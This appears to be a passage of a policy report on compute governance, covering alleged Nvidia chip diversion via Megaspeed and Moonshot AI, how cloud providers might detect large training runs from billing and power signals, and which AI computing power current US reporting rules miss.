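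Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out in Southeast Asia, is a much harder case. Its largest client is reportedly the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The United States tolerated such rentals at the time, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). More seriously, Megaspeed is accused of helping send the chips themselves to China, which would have been illegal without a license.

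Server makers that buy from Nvidia must show that their customers have three years of corporate records and are not majority-owned by Chinese nationals. The Financial Times, as quoted in NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, found that executives at a Chinese gaming company had planned to get around this by buying an existing offshore company. In 2023 Alice Huang, a Chinese executive, acquired the Singapore unit of another gaming company and renamed it Megaspeed. The unit dated from 2015, so it came with eight years of records.

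Nvidia said in December 2025 that its inquiry had found no diverted chips and no Chinese shareholders. This does not necessarily contradict the Financial Times, because Megaspeed now belongs to Swiftdata, a Singapore company set up in October 2023, and an ownership check shows only who owns a company on that day. Such a check may also miss a lender with much at stake, which can have considerable influence without owning shares. ABP Live reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024, and that Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion between 2023 and 2024. Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* adds that corporate filings link Megaspeed's subsidiaries to Alibaba through pledged collateral.

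The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and sent agents to Megaspeed's office that June, according to The Jakarta Post's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer* notes that the two departments disclosed no charges when they confirmed all this on November 16, 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense, but barred her from the country for giving investigators inaccurate information that played down her role in the company.

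Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary, Speedmatrix, sent chips on to other countries. Speedmatrix is a tenant in other companies' data centers, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Each data center's owner therefore deals with Speedmatrix, which brings its own chips, and does not need to know who rents them. Malaysia's trade minister has since said that data centers must disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Those disclosures could reveal missing chips, which checking a customer's identity would not do.

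In July 2026 the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of acquiring servers with advanced Nvidia chips and using them in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not comment at the time. It would have needed a license to receive the servers, but renting them from a Thai owner might well have been lawful.

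CNBC then reported, citing four unnamed people, that Moonshot had tried to rent Blackwell chips in Europe. One mentioned groups of 8,000 or more chips, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). Two said Moonshot mainly wanted to run its model for users, while another knew of interest in training. None said Moonshot had closed a deal. A cloud company reportedly asked Moonshot to pay 30 to 50 percent more up front than a non-Chinese customer, to protect itself and its lenders against a future ban. That gives Chinese customers a reason to hide their identity even where the rental is legal.

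The third claim comes from documents filed with regulators in Beijing. According to Bloomberg's account of them, in The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, Moonshot signed contracts in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens* reports that the filings listed the servers in China. This may therefore have been a breach of the ban on sales to China rather than renting abroad. Moonshot disputed the documents, and its name disappeared from the filings after Bloomberg asked about them.

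The published accounts of these cases do not credit any cloud provider with reporting its customer. Journalists and government investigators pieced the cases together from trade data, foreign filings, site visits and interviews. Providers had little legal duty to report, so this is not evidence that they would fail if they had one. But it suggests that officials should check providers' reports against other records.

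### What a training cap needs from a name

If Selat Data hides Tanjong's parent, it gets around the export control. But its bill still shows 21.6 million chip-hours, which is enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP no matter who owns the company.

The owner's identity matters under a cap when the developer uses several accounts. Suppose Tanjong sets up six companies and has each rent 60 H100s for 90 days, passing the half-trained model from one to the next. At 40 percent of peak performance, each company's chips perform about 1.8 × 10²³ operations. Each account stays well below the cap, but over about a year and a half the six together perform 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which exceeds the cap.

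To catch this, an official only has to learn that the six accounts have the same owner, not that the owner is Tanjong. That is easier, and weak evidence can help. A bank account reveals little about who is behind one company, but if six companies pay from the same account, they are probably connected. The same is true of login addresses and telephone numbers, and even of a false name if the developer uses it twice.

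A careful developer would use six nominees, six banks and six providers. Providers would then have to share their records to look for a link, and they might still find none. They would also get false matches, because hundreds of unrelated companies can have the same nominee director. Officials could let providers rent only a small amount of computing power to any customer whose owners they have not verified. Tanjong would then need many more than six companies, each with its own plausible documents, and would have more chances to make a mistake.

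Officials also need to know who is behind an account if they want to punish someone. A provider can switch off Selat's machines without knowing who owns the company, but a fine does little to punish a company with no assets, and its nominee director may know nothing about the training. Red River Models, by contrast, has an office in Winnipeg, directors and a reputation to lose. If officials cannot find anyone like that behind an account, they could hold the provider responsible instead, since it has a known address and valuable chips. That would give the provider a strong reason to turn away customers it cannot identify.

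## Can a cloud provider tell that a customer is training a large model?

A cloud provider can use its billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. It can also often recognize training from how the chips draw power and exchange data. In 2026, researchers correctly identified whether undisguised work was training more than 95 percent of the time, and they caught many deliberate attempts to disguise it. But their tests used either eight chips at most or simulated data centers.

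### What the provider sees

Suppose Red River Models rents 8,192 H100s for 30 days and says it will use them to serve a chatbot. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws partly on privacy policies and six interviews with providers to describe what a provider could know about such a customer. The bill shows the number and type of chips and the hours used, which the customer can hardly falsify. The provider also knows how it has connected the servers, and a large training run needs fast links between them. It measures the machines' power draw and the data they exchange to keep them working properly, and it meters the data entering and leaving the cluster. If Red River also rents storage, the provider can see how much data the chips read from it and write to it, for instance when a developer saves copies of a partly trained model.

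Some providers also record how busy each chip is. Recording this is harder on a bare-metal server, where the customer controls all the software, though the provider still controls the network.

Providers do not normally look at the customer's code, data or training settings. Red River can encrypt its files in storage and on the network, but a chip ordinarily works on decrypted data, which whoever controls the machine could in principle read. Confidential computing prevents this by running the program in a sealed part of the processor called a "trusted execution environment", which the H100 has. The provider then could not read the program or the model's weights, but it would still know that 8,192 chips had run for 30 days and roughly how much electricity they had used.

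### How much training a bill allows

The estimate needs four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds. At 16 bits and full utilization, Red River's rental comes to

8,192 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 1 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 40 percent utilization it is about 8.4 × 10²⁴. With 8-bit numbers both figures double.

Utilization is the least certain of the four, partly because the word has two meanings. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy. The formula needs the share of its peak arithmetic speed that the chip achieves, which is usually lower because a busy chip spends much of its time waiting for data. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts utilization in training at close to 80 percent, probably in the first sense. A provider that used that number in the formula would estimate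 1.7 × 10²⁵, twice the result at 40 percent.

Heim and colleagues suggest improving the estimate with measurements, such as the number of instructions each chip executes or the data flowing to and from its memory. Power draw also helps, but it does not rise in proportion to the number of calculations.

How much this precision matters depends on the cap. Red River could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations at 5 percent utilization, so the exact figure is unimportant. To exceed a cap of 10²⁵, it would need 48 percent. Whether it did so can't be determined from the bill alone, but a good measurement might show it.

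Even an exact count of operations would give only an upper limit on the size of a training run on these machines. The 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations could be one large run, 84 separate runs of 10²³, or a month of answering customers' questions. The count also leaves out any earlier training the model had elsewhere.

Usage records are therefore better at clearing customers than at convicting them. Heim and colleagues expected very few customers to have enough chips for the largest runs, so a provider could ignore nearly everyone else. (They say that a run of 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. With the peak speed used here, about 38,000 would do.)

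### What training looks like from outside

Workload classification means attempting to identify a computing job from signals that can be measured from outside it. In pre-training, the chips have to exchange results at every step. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), power use drops by about 30 percent when the chips switch from computing to communicating, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls at the same time.

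A chatbot has no common rhythm, because its users send questions at random times. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes training as a nearly constant load when averaged over an hour, staying close to the equipment's rated power for days or months. That load can span thousands of chips, as with Meta's Llama 3 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3 percent of power capacity to spare, compared with 21 percent for inference (running a finished model). Network traffic also differs, because a training cluster sends large, regular transfers between its servers and little to the internet, while a chatbot receives and answers requests all day.

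Scientific programs often use longer number formats than AI does, and some chip counters record which format is used. Power draw can also differ. *Minos* (2026) compared a Llama model answering prompts on an AMD chip with LSMS, a scientific program. The Llama model caused power spikes throughout, while LSMS left the chip near idle most of the time, with rare, large bursts. Other simulations keep chips busy continuously, so this power pattern can't be used to identify scientific programs in general.

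Reinforcement learning is harder to identify as training. The chips run inference while the model attempts tasks, and only the weight updates that follow look like ordinary training. A developer can run the two steps on separate groups of chips. A detector watching the first group would then correctly report inference, even though everything those chips produce is used to train a model. The attempts may also vary in length and use outside tools, which makes the chips' activity less regular. The provider might still notice updated weights arriving at the first group at intervals.

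Heim and colleagues classed reinforcement learning as "enhancement", which means refining a finished model with a smaller dataset, and thought classification was likely to work for large pre-training and inference jobs. This was a reasonable starting point in 2024, but it is less adequate for a cap that counts the attempts made in reinforcement learning. None of the 2026 experiments below has a category for reinforcement learning.

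### Tests against disguised training

Early studies tested classifiers on workloads that no one was trying to disguise. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy, using an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that researchers ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and that a customer might disguise its work.

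In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried both to hide training and to detect it. One adversary they considered is a cloud tenant who controls the software on a rented machine but not the provider's own software or hardware. Each second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, including power, temperature and memory use. They did this for 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, using one to eight chips at a time. Their classifier, a large collection of decision trees that vote, separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

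They then went through five rounds of inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family of disguises out of the training at a time. The classifier detected an average of 95.2 percent of runs when the disguise had been designed without access to it. When the evader knew how an earlier version worked, detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 87 percent. The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised runs on several chips, perhaps because the traffic between chips gives it more information.

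Rahman and Tajdari think the physics of training makes it easier to detect. Working out how to adjust the model takes about twice as much computation as producing an answer, so training on a piece of text uses about three times as much energy as reading it. But a provider does not know how much text its customer has processed, and a chatbot with enough users to process three times as much text could use the same energy.

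The readings also have to be genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that software collects the readings, and whoever controls that software can invent them or replay old ones. An ordinary cloud tenant may be unable to do this, but a bare-metal customer has more control, and a provider that wanted to protect its customer could do it easily. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and measured the current from outside. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models not used to train the classifier.

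They recorded another 680 samples of training disguised with one of four strategies. They tested the classifier on each strategy after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the samples for three of the strategies. The detection rate for the remaining strategy was lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule based on a characteristic dip in power raised that rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

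A probe on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson and colleagues asked what a single meter on a building's power supply could detect. The rhythm of training speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or networks become congested, so they used a method from sonar that tracks a changing frequency. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

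Those readings were simulated, because data center companies don't share measurements of whole facilities. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their model on published measurements but had to construct the inference part themselves. A real data center might also have batteries that smooth its demand to help the power grid, and these could flatten the signal unless the inspector put the meter between the batteries and the computers.

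Of the eight disguises simulated, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step evaded detection for long. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but a test that accumulated evidence over time caught 87 percent of the runs within a day. In small experiments, this disguise needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. If that held at Red River's scale, the 30-day rental would take 58 days, and at the illustrative $2 per chip-hour its cost would rise from $11.8 million to $22.8 million. A government could afford that, although the extra chip-hours would appear on the bill.

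In all three studies, a researcher played the uncooperative customer. None tested detection on a paying customer using a commercial cluster of thousands of chips in a building shared with other tenants.

### Checking what the customer declares

If Red River has declared that it is serving a chatbot, the provider only has to notice when the chips' behavior no longer matches that use, rather than recognize every kind of training. Heim and colleagues proposed collecting such declarations, comparing them automatically with the signals, and investigating the doubtful cases.

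*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the current a GPU draws can reveal hidden training, using one H200 and a small language model. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of the current while the chip was idle, reading prompts or writing answers. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples of hidden training, including training disguised in five ways that were absent from those recordings. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

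One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held for each of Red River's chips separately, the provider would get about 930 false alarms an hour. It could instead monitor a sample of chips, or respond only when many chips trigger alarms together, since a large training run uses thousands at once.

The method can also fail if the customer secretly trains while the provider is making the initial recordings of its "normal" work, because the detector can learn to accept training and later miss it. Kimpson found that training in about 5 percent of the samples used to set the alarm level was enough to make the detector miss training disguised in one way. Testing the detector on known training exposes some faults of this kind, but it did not expose that one. The provider or an inspector would have to supervise the recording, and presumably repeat it when Red River changed its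 model.

Logs can also provide evidence if an auditor can trust them. Rahman and Tajdari say that trustworthy readings from the chips require a path to the counters that the operator cannot alter, signatures that prevent anyone from resending old readings, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. An auditor could also compare the logs with the bill and the electricity meter, but neither comparison would show which model the chips had worked on.

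In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to detect large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. Weights change throughout training, so each copy identifies a particular run at a particular stage. The developer would keep a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate copies of the model.

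Inspectors would later choose chips at random and ask the developer for the transcript of the training that produced each snapshot. Repeating part of that training should reproduce the stored weights. If it does, the inspectors can calculate the run's size from the transcript and compare it with the cap. A snapshot with no matching transcript suggests a hidden run. To protect trade secrets, the chip would log only a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them.

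Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. Suppose a provider owns 100,000 and a forbidden run used 8,192 of them, each of which stored a snapshot. If inspectors pick 50 at random, the chance that they miss every chip in the run is

(1 − 0.08192)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percent. Snapshots should also help with reinforcement learning, because a chatbot's weights stay the same until the company releases a new version, while the weights on chips that generate training attempts keep changing.

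In a cloud, the provider has the chips and the customer has the transcript, so both would have to cooperate. Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory, since a developer could otherwise train on chips that no inspector knew about. He acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features or might be impossible to locate. He presented the scheme as an outline with unsolved technical problems.

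In a follow-up the same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed a way to check what data a model was trained on, but according to Heim and colleagues it requires the developer to share sensitive data with the checker. Confidential computing might avoid this by letting the sealed part of the chip certify a fact about a run, such as its size, without exposing anything else. Heim and colleagues considered that promising but unproven for training. The 2026 experiments had the same aim as Shavit's work, but they used physical signals and did not test his snapshots.

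| Evidence | What it could establish | Access needed beyond a customer report |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | The most computation the customer could have done | None, if the report includes chips and hours |
| Declaration checked against signals | Whether the chips are doing the declared work | Supervised recordings of that work, then continuous measurement |
| Audited chip logs | Whether the activity resembled training | Protected counters, signed records and an independent auditor |
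| Outside power probe | The same, without trusting the provider's software | Entry to the data center and equipment that only the inspector controls |
| Weight snapshots | Which run produced the weights, and its size | New chip software, training transcripts, random inspections and a register of chips |

### How many alarms would be real?

Accuracy of 98 percent sounds better than it is when violations are rare. Take 1,000 large rentals in a year (this number and the others in the example are invented). In 200 of them the customer openly declares training. The other 800 customers declare something else, but five of them are secretly training. A detector catches 98 percent of hidden training and wrongly flags 3 percent of honest work:

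- real alarms: 5 × 0.98 ≈ 5
- false alarms: 795 × 0.03 ≈ 24

About one alarm in six is real. If the five disguise their work so well that the detector catches only 43 percent, it finds two, and the share of alarms that are real falls to one in twelve.

A provider could tolerate making twenty-nine inquiries a year when each customer is spending millions of dollars, because it can phone the customer and ask for an explanation. But if a low cap brought in 100,000 rentals, with the same five offenders, there would be about 3,000 false alarms.

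The detector could also correctly identify the 200 declared training runs and still be of little help, because officials want to know whether any of those runs is too large. They need the compute estimate or the transcript to determine that.

Published error rates often apply to seconds of activity rather than a whole rental. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06 percent false-alarm rate is for 30-second windows. A 30-day rental contains 86,400 of those, so counting each flag as an alarm would produce more than 2,600 false alarms per chip. The test by Kimpson and colleagues that adds up evidence over time is designed to keep false alarms to 0.1 percent of runs however long the meter operates, which would mean fewer than one false alarm in the invented example.

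That guarantee assumes that mistakes occur independently, but some honest customers would look suspicious all the time. Kimpson and colleagues mention companies that process large batches of prompts, which can produce a regular cycle much like that of training. Such a customer would trigger the alarm on all 30 days. Someone would have to investigate once and record the explanation.

Heim and colleagues worried that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a provider had to report customers to a regulator. A provider can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to prefer a less sensitive detector and regulators a more sensitive one. A rule like the 2024 proposal, which would require providers to report only training of which they have "knowledge", also gives them a reason not to install a detector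 at all.

### Does this require looking at customers' secrets?

Customers rent machines on the understanding that the provider will leave their code and data alone. Requiring providers to monitor customers could expose trade secrets, and Heim and colleagues add that it could conflict with European limits on using personal data for new purposes. Power readings could also reveal sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have recovered a model's design, and even its weights, from chips' physical signals.

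Heim and colleagues reply that providers already collect most of the data they need for billing and maintenance, and that they could limit reports to customers they have reasonable grounds to suspect of a violation. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings also contain no code, data or weights. A provider can rule out most customers as the source of a very large training run by checking how many chips they use and for how many hours, without inspecting what they run.

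The reply is weaker for the remaining customers, because billing data cannot distinguish Red River's chatbot from a forbidden model. The provider has to collect more revealing data, at least from these customers, though it need not be very detailed. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but their accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, which is still about 39,000 a second. Whether a competitor who obtained those readings could learn anything about the model is a separate question.

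## Which training would never appear in a report on cloud customers?

A company that trains a model on its own chips has no cloud provider to report it, and several of the largest AI developers do this. The January 2024 proposal would also have left out every American customer. The November 2026 rule does not apply to data centers inside the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are. Neither measure covers a Chinese data center that serves Chinese users.

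### Counting the chips

Nobody keeps a full register of AI chips, so estimates of these gaps start from what chip makers sell. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, estimates those sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which uses Epoch's data.

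Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But the owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch counts a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's. The data also do not show which country a chip is in, and they include chips received but not yet installed. A sizeable "Other" category contains smaller cloud companies, national laboratories and businesses that buy their own machines.

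Epoch AI has since published two more datasets. *AI chips* uses customs records and estimates of Chinese production to work out where the chips went. It estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the other dataset, which estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025. This dataset does not separate training from research or from running finished models, and it includes no Chinese developer.

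All these totals are already out of date because the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The gaps also overlap (a smuggled chip may be in a Chinese army data center), so their sizes cannot simply be added.

### Developers with their own chips

The 2024 proposal would have covered transactions between an American provider and a foreign person. When Google trains a Gemini model on its own machines, no such transaction takes place. The 2026 rule does not apply either, because Google is not a restricted-country company.

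Epoch's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.58 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, about 1 million for Meta's main AI laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The three estimates add up to 3.2 million, or about 15 percent of the world total. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

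The gap of 3.2 million is approximate, because Meta rents some of its computing power from Google and CoreWeave. But Google and Meta own many more chips, which they use to choose advertisements and posts for their users. They could switch some of those chips to training, and no customer report would show it.

To close this gap, governments would have to require reports from the developer or the owner of the machines. They would at least know which sites to ask about, because the largest data centers use too much power and land to hide from satellites and grid monitoring (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Satellite images cannot show how many operations went into a model, though, so officials would still need the company's records.

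### American customers

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's largest AI developers, own very few of the chips they use. They rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million. The 2024 proposal would not have required a report on either company. The 2026 rule would apply to them only if they used a data center abroad and trained or supplied a model for a restricted-country company.

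This gap is technically the easiest to close, since the provider already has the bills and would only need to stop treating Americans differently. The legal obstacle is bigger, because the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal concern dealings with foreigners. Commerce would need a different statute to demand the same report about a laboratory in San Francisco.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30 percent of the total. Epoch concludes that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. Officials could concentrate on a few companies like these if the cap were 10²⁶ operations, but with a cap of 10²⁴ they would also have to consider many of the other users.

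### The data center's owner and location

The 2024 proposal would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches. It would not have treated an Irish subsidiary, which is legally a separate, foreign company, as an American provider. Commenters had told the Bureau of Industry and Security that including subsidiaries would go beyond the 2021 executive order.

If the Irish subsidiary only resold capacity from its American parent, the proposal's duties for foreign resellers could still have covered it. The gap consists of subsidiaries that own data centers and sign contracts with customers themselves. Its size is unknown because Epoch counts a subsidiary's chips as the parent's. It must be less than the roughly 18 percent of AI computing power outside the United States and China, since foreign companies own part of that. Commerce could have extended the duty to any foreign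 company that an American one controls, as American sanctions on Iran do.

The 2026 rule applies to data centers abroad regardless of who owns them, so it does not have that gap. But it leaves out data centers in the United States because, as National Law Review explains, chips installed there have never been exported. Under the rule, Tanjong Analytics, whose parent is in Shenzhen, would need a license to use 10,000 H100s in Johor but not to rent the same chips in Virginia.

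Commerce would largely close this gap by finalizing the 2024 proposal, which would require the Virginia provider to identify Tanjong and report any sufficiently large training run. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS another way to act.

Nobody knows how much US cloud computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and its author is not aware of any provider that gives the government a figure. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, even the low figure would increase China's access to advanced computing power by about 60 percent. Customer reports could show how much Chinese companies rent from the providers that had to file them.

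Training on foreign companies' clouds can also go unreported. The 2024 proposal would have covered those companies only when they resold American capacity. WilmerHale notes that the 2026 rule imposes duties on operators outside the United States that have American chips, but those duties concern only restricted-country companies. If Red River Models of Winnipeg rents from a Norwegian company in Norway, neither measure produces a report.

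The main American cloud companies have about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had bought legally or made about 1.2 million by the end of 2025, judging from Epoch's figures on smuggling. That leaves at most 2.8 million for foreign clouds outside China, and the true figure is lower because the 2.8 million also includes small American clouds and laboratories. Getting reports on the foreign clouds' customers would require similar know-your-customer laws in the countries where those clouds operate.

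The 2024 proposal also may not cover managed platforms, where the provider runs much of the software and the customer supplies the data and settings. A customer can train a model this way without renting bare machines. IAPS found the same gap in the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act and recommends that Congress name such platforms explicitly. None of the ownership datasets counts managed platforms separately.

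### China's own data centers

No American cloud rule can make a Chinese operator report a Chinese customer. The 2026 rule restricts the supply of American chips to Chinese operators' data centers, but it does not constrain those that use Huawei chips.

Estimates of China's share of AI computing power differ because they measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China 15 percent of the performance of the supercomputers in its dataset. Epoch's estimate from customs and production data is about 10 percent. The 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had bought legally or made amount to about 6 percent, but that figure excludes smuggled and rented chips.

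Lists of data centers also miss some computing capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its Chinese data cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives two independent estimates of China's total that don't rely on such lists. One writer added up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI work needs and got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, though the second writer says both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

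Individual Chinese sites can be much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a developer doesn't need a giant site to break a low cap. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 90 days on 325 H100s, less than 0.03 percent of the 1.2 million.

Only the Chinese government could close this gap, by requiring its data centers to report and letting foreign inspectors check the reports.

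### Governments and armies

A foreign government ministry that rented from an American cloud provider would have counted as a foreign customer under the 2024 proposal, but one that used its own data center would have had no provider to report it. The proposal would not have covered an American agency, whether it rented or owned its computers.

None of these datasets shows how much AI computing power governments have. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the share belonging to governments and universities had shrunk as companies built more. Epoch puts American national laboratories in the "Other" category. Nvidia attributes about 15 percent of its 2025 AI sales to "sovereign AI", meaning projects that non-US governments support, but companies appear to own most of these projects.

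A secret military site would be missing from a list of data centers, but any Nvidia chips it used would still appear in Nvidia's sales, probably under a contractor's name. Chips that a state made secretly for itself would not appear in any of the data. A treaty would have to cover government training runs explicitly, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, and rely on inspections and intelligence services. Armies may object to those inspections more than companies would.

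### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total. That many H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations. A thousandth of them could perform 2 × 10²⁴ in the same time, twice the draft treaty's limit for a new model.

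Epoch combined indictments and press reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains with a separate estimate of how many dealers in China sell such chips and how many chips each dealer handles. Two alleged schemes account for nearly 90 percent of the diversion in its database, measured in H100-equivalents. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of running one of them. The other involves Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, and Epoch allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing.

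The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but says the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

Other evidence suggests that some chip diversion remains undetected. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips because it examined only six months of government records.

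Exporting these chips without a license is already illegal, so the gap is in enforcement. Customer reports cannot help once an operator who will not file them has the chips. A register of every chip's owner could show that some were missing. Rahman describes another proposal, in which chips answer signals from servers at known locations and the delay shows how far away each chip can be. This would work only for chips built or updated to do it.

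### Rentals below the thresholds

Both American measures leave out smaller rentals, and a customer just below the export threshold can still perform 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days. None of the datasets sorts rentals by size, so the amount of computing power below either threshold is unknown. Lower thresholds would cover more of that computing power, along with many ordinary businesses.

### One run spread over several sites

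Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Newer methods need far less communication between chips at different sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites share their changes, average them and continue training from the result.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralized training, which relies on contributions from a community. Either can evade a rule that is applied to one cluster or provider at a time.

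Published runs of this kind are still fairly small. Kryś and colleagues knew of startups that had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents. The largest run Rahman found produced Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters, and took 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is about half the draft treaty's limit and less than a hundredth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

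To estimate what larger runs would lose, Rahman built a simulator around a simple relation:

effective computation = operations performed × efficiency

Rahman works at MIRI, where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, and tested the treaty's rules by simulating training across many small sites joined by ordinary internet connections. Effective operations are the number a single data center would need for the same training. Efficiency was about 80 percent at 10²⁴ effective operations and 37 percent at 10²⁵, where a developer has to perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ actual operations. Most of the loss occurs because the copies of the model learn from different data and become less alike, which makes their average less useful.

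The cost therefore rises much faster than the amount of training. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $1.6 million for 10²⁴ operations and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶, over two thousand times as much money for a hundred times as much training. Many organizations could afford to break a low cap this way. Only a very rich company or a government could do so at 10²⁶, and the resulting model would be no better than one trained efficiently in one place with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

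Splitting training across a few large data centers would lose much less efficiency than splitting it across hundreds of small ones. Rahman cites a 2025 study in which Sevilla and Troynikov judged it feasible to train on 23 large sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber and drawing a combined 10 gigawatts. A developer might split a run this way openly, because no local power grid can supply all of it.

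Rahman's figures are extrapolated from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, and the simulator assumes that the developer never runs out of new training data. Covenant-72B provides one check at a larger scale, where compressing the exchanged changes reduced quality less than Rahman had first assumed. The claim that distributed training can exceed a cap of 10²⁴ seems well supported, but the results near 10²⁶ are much less certain.

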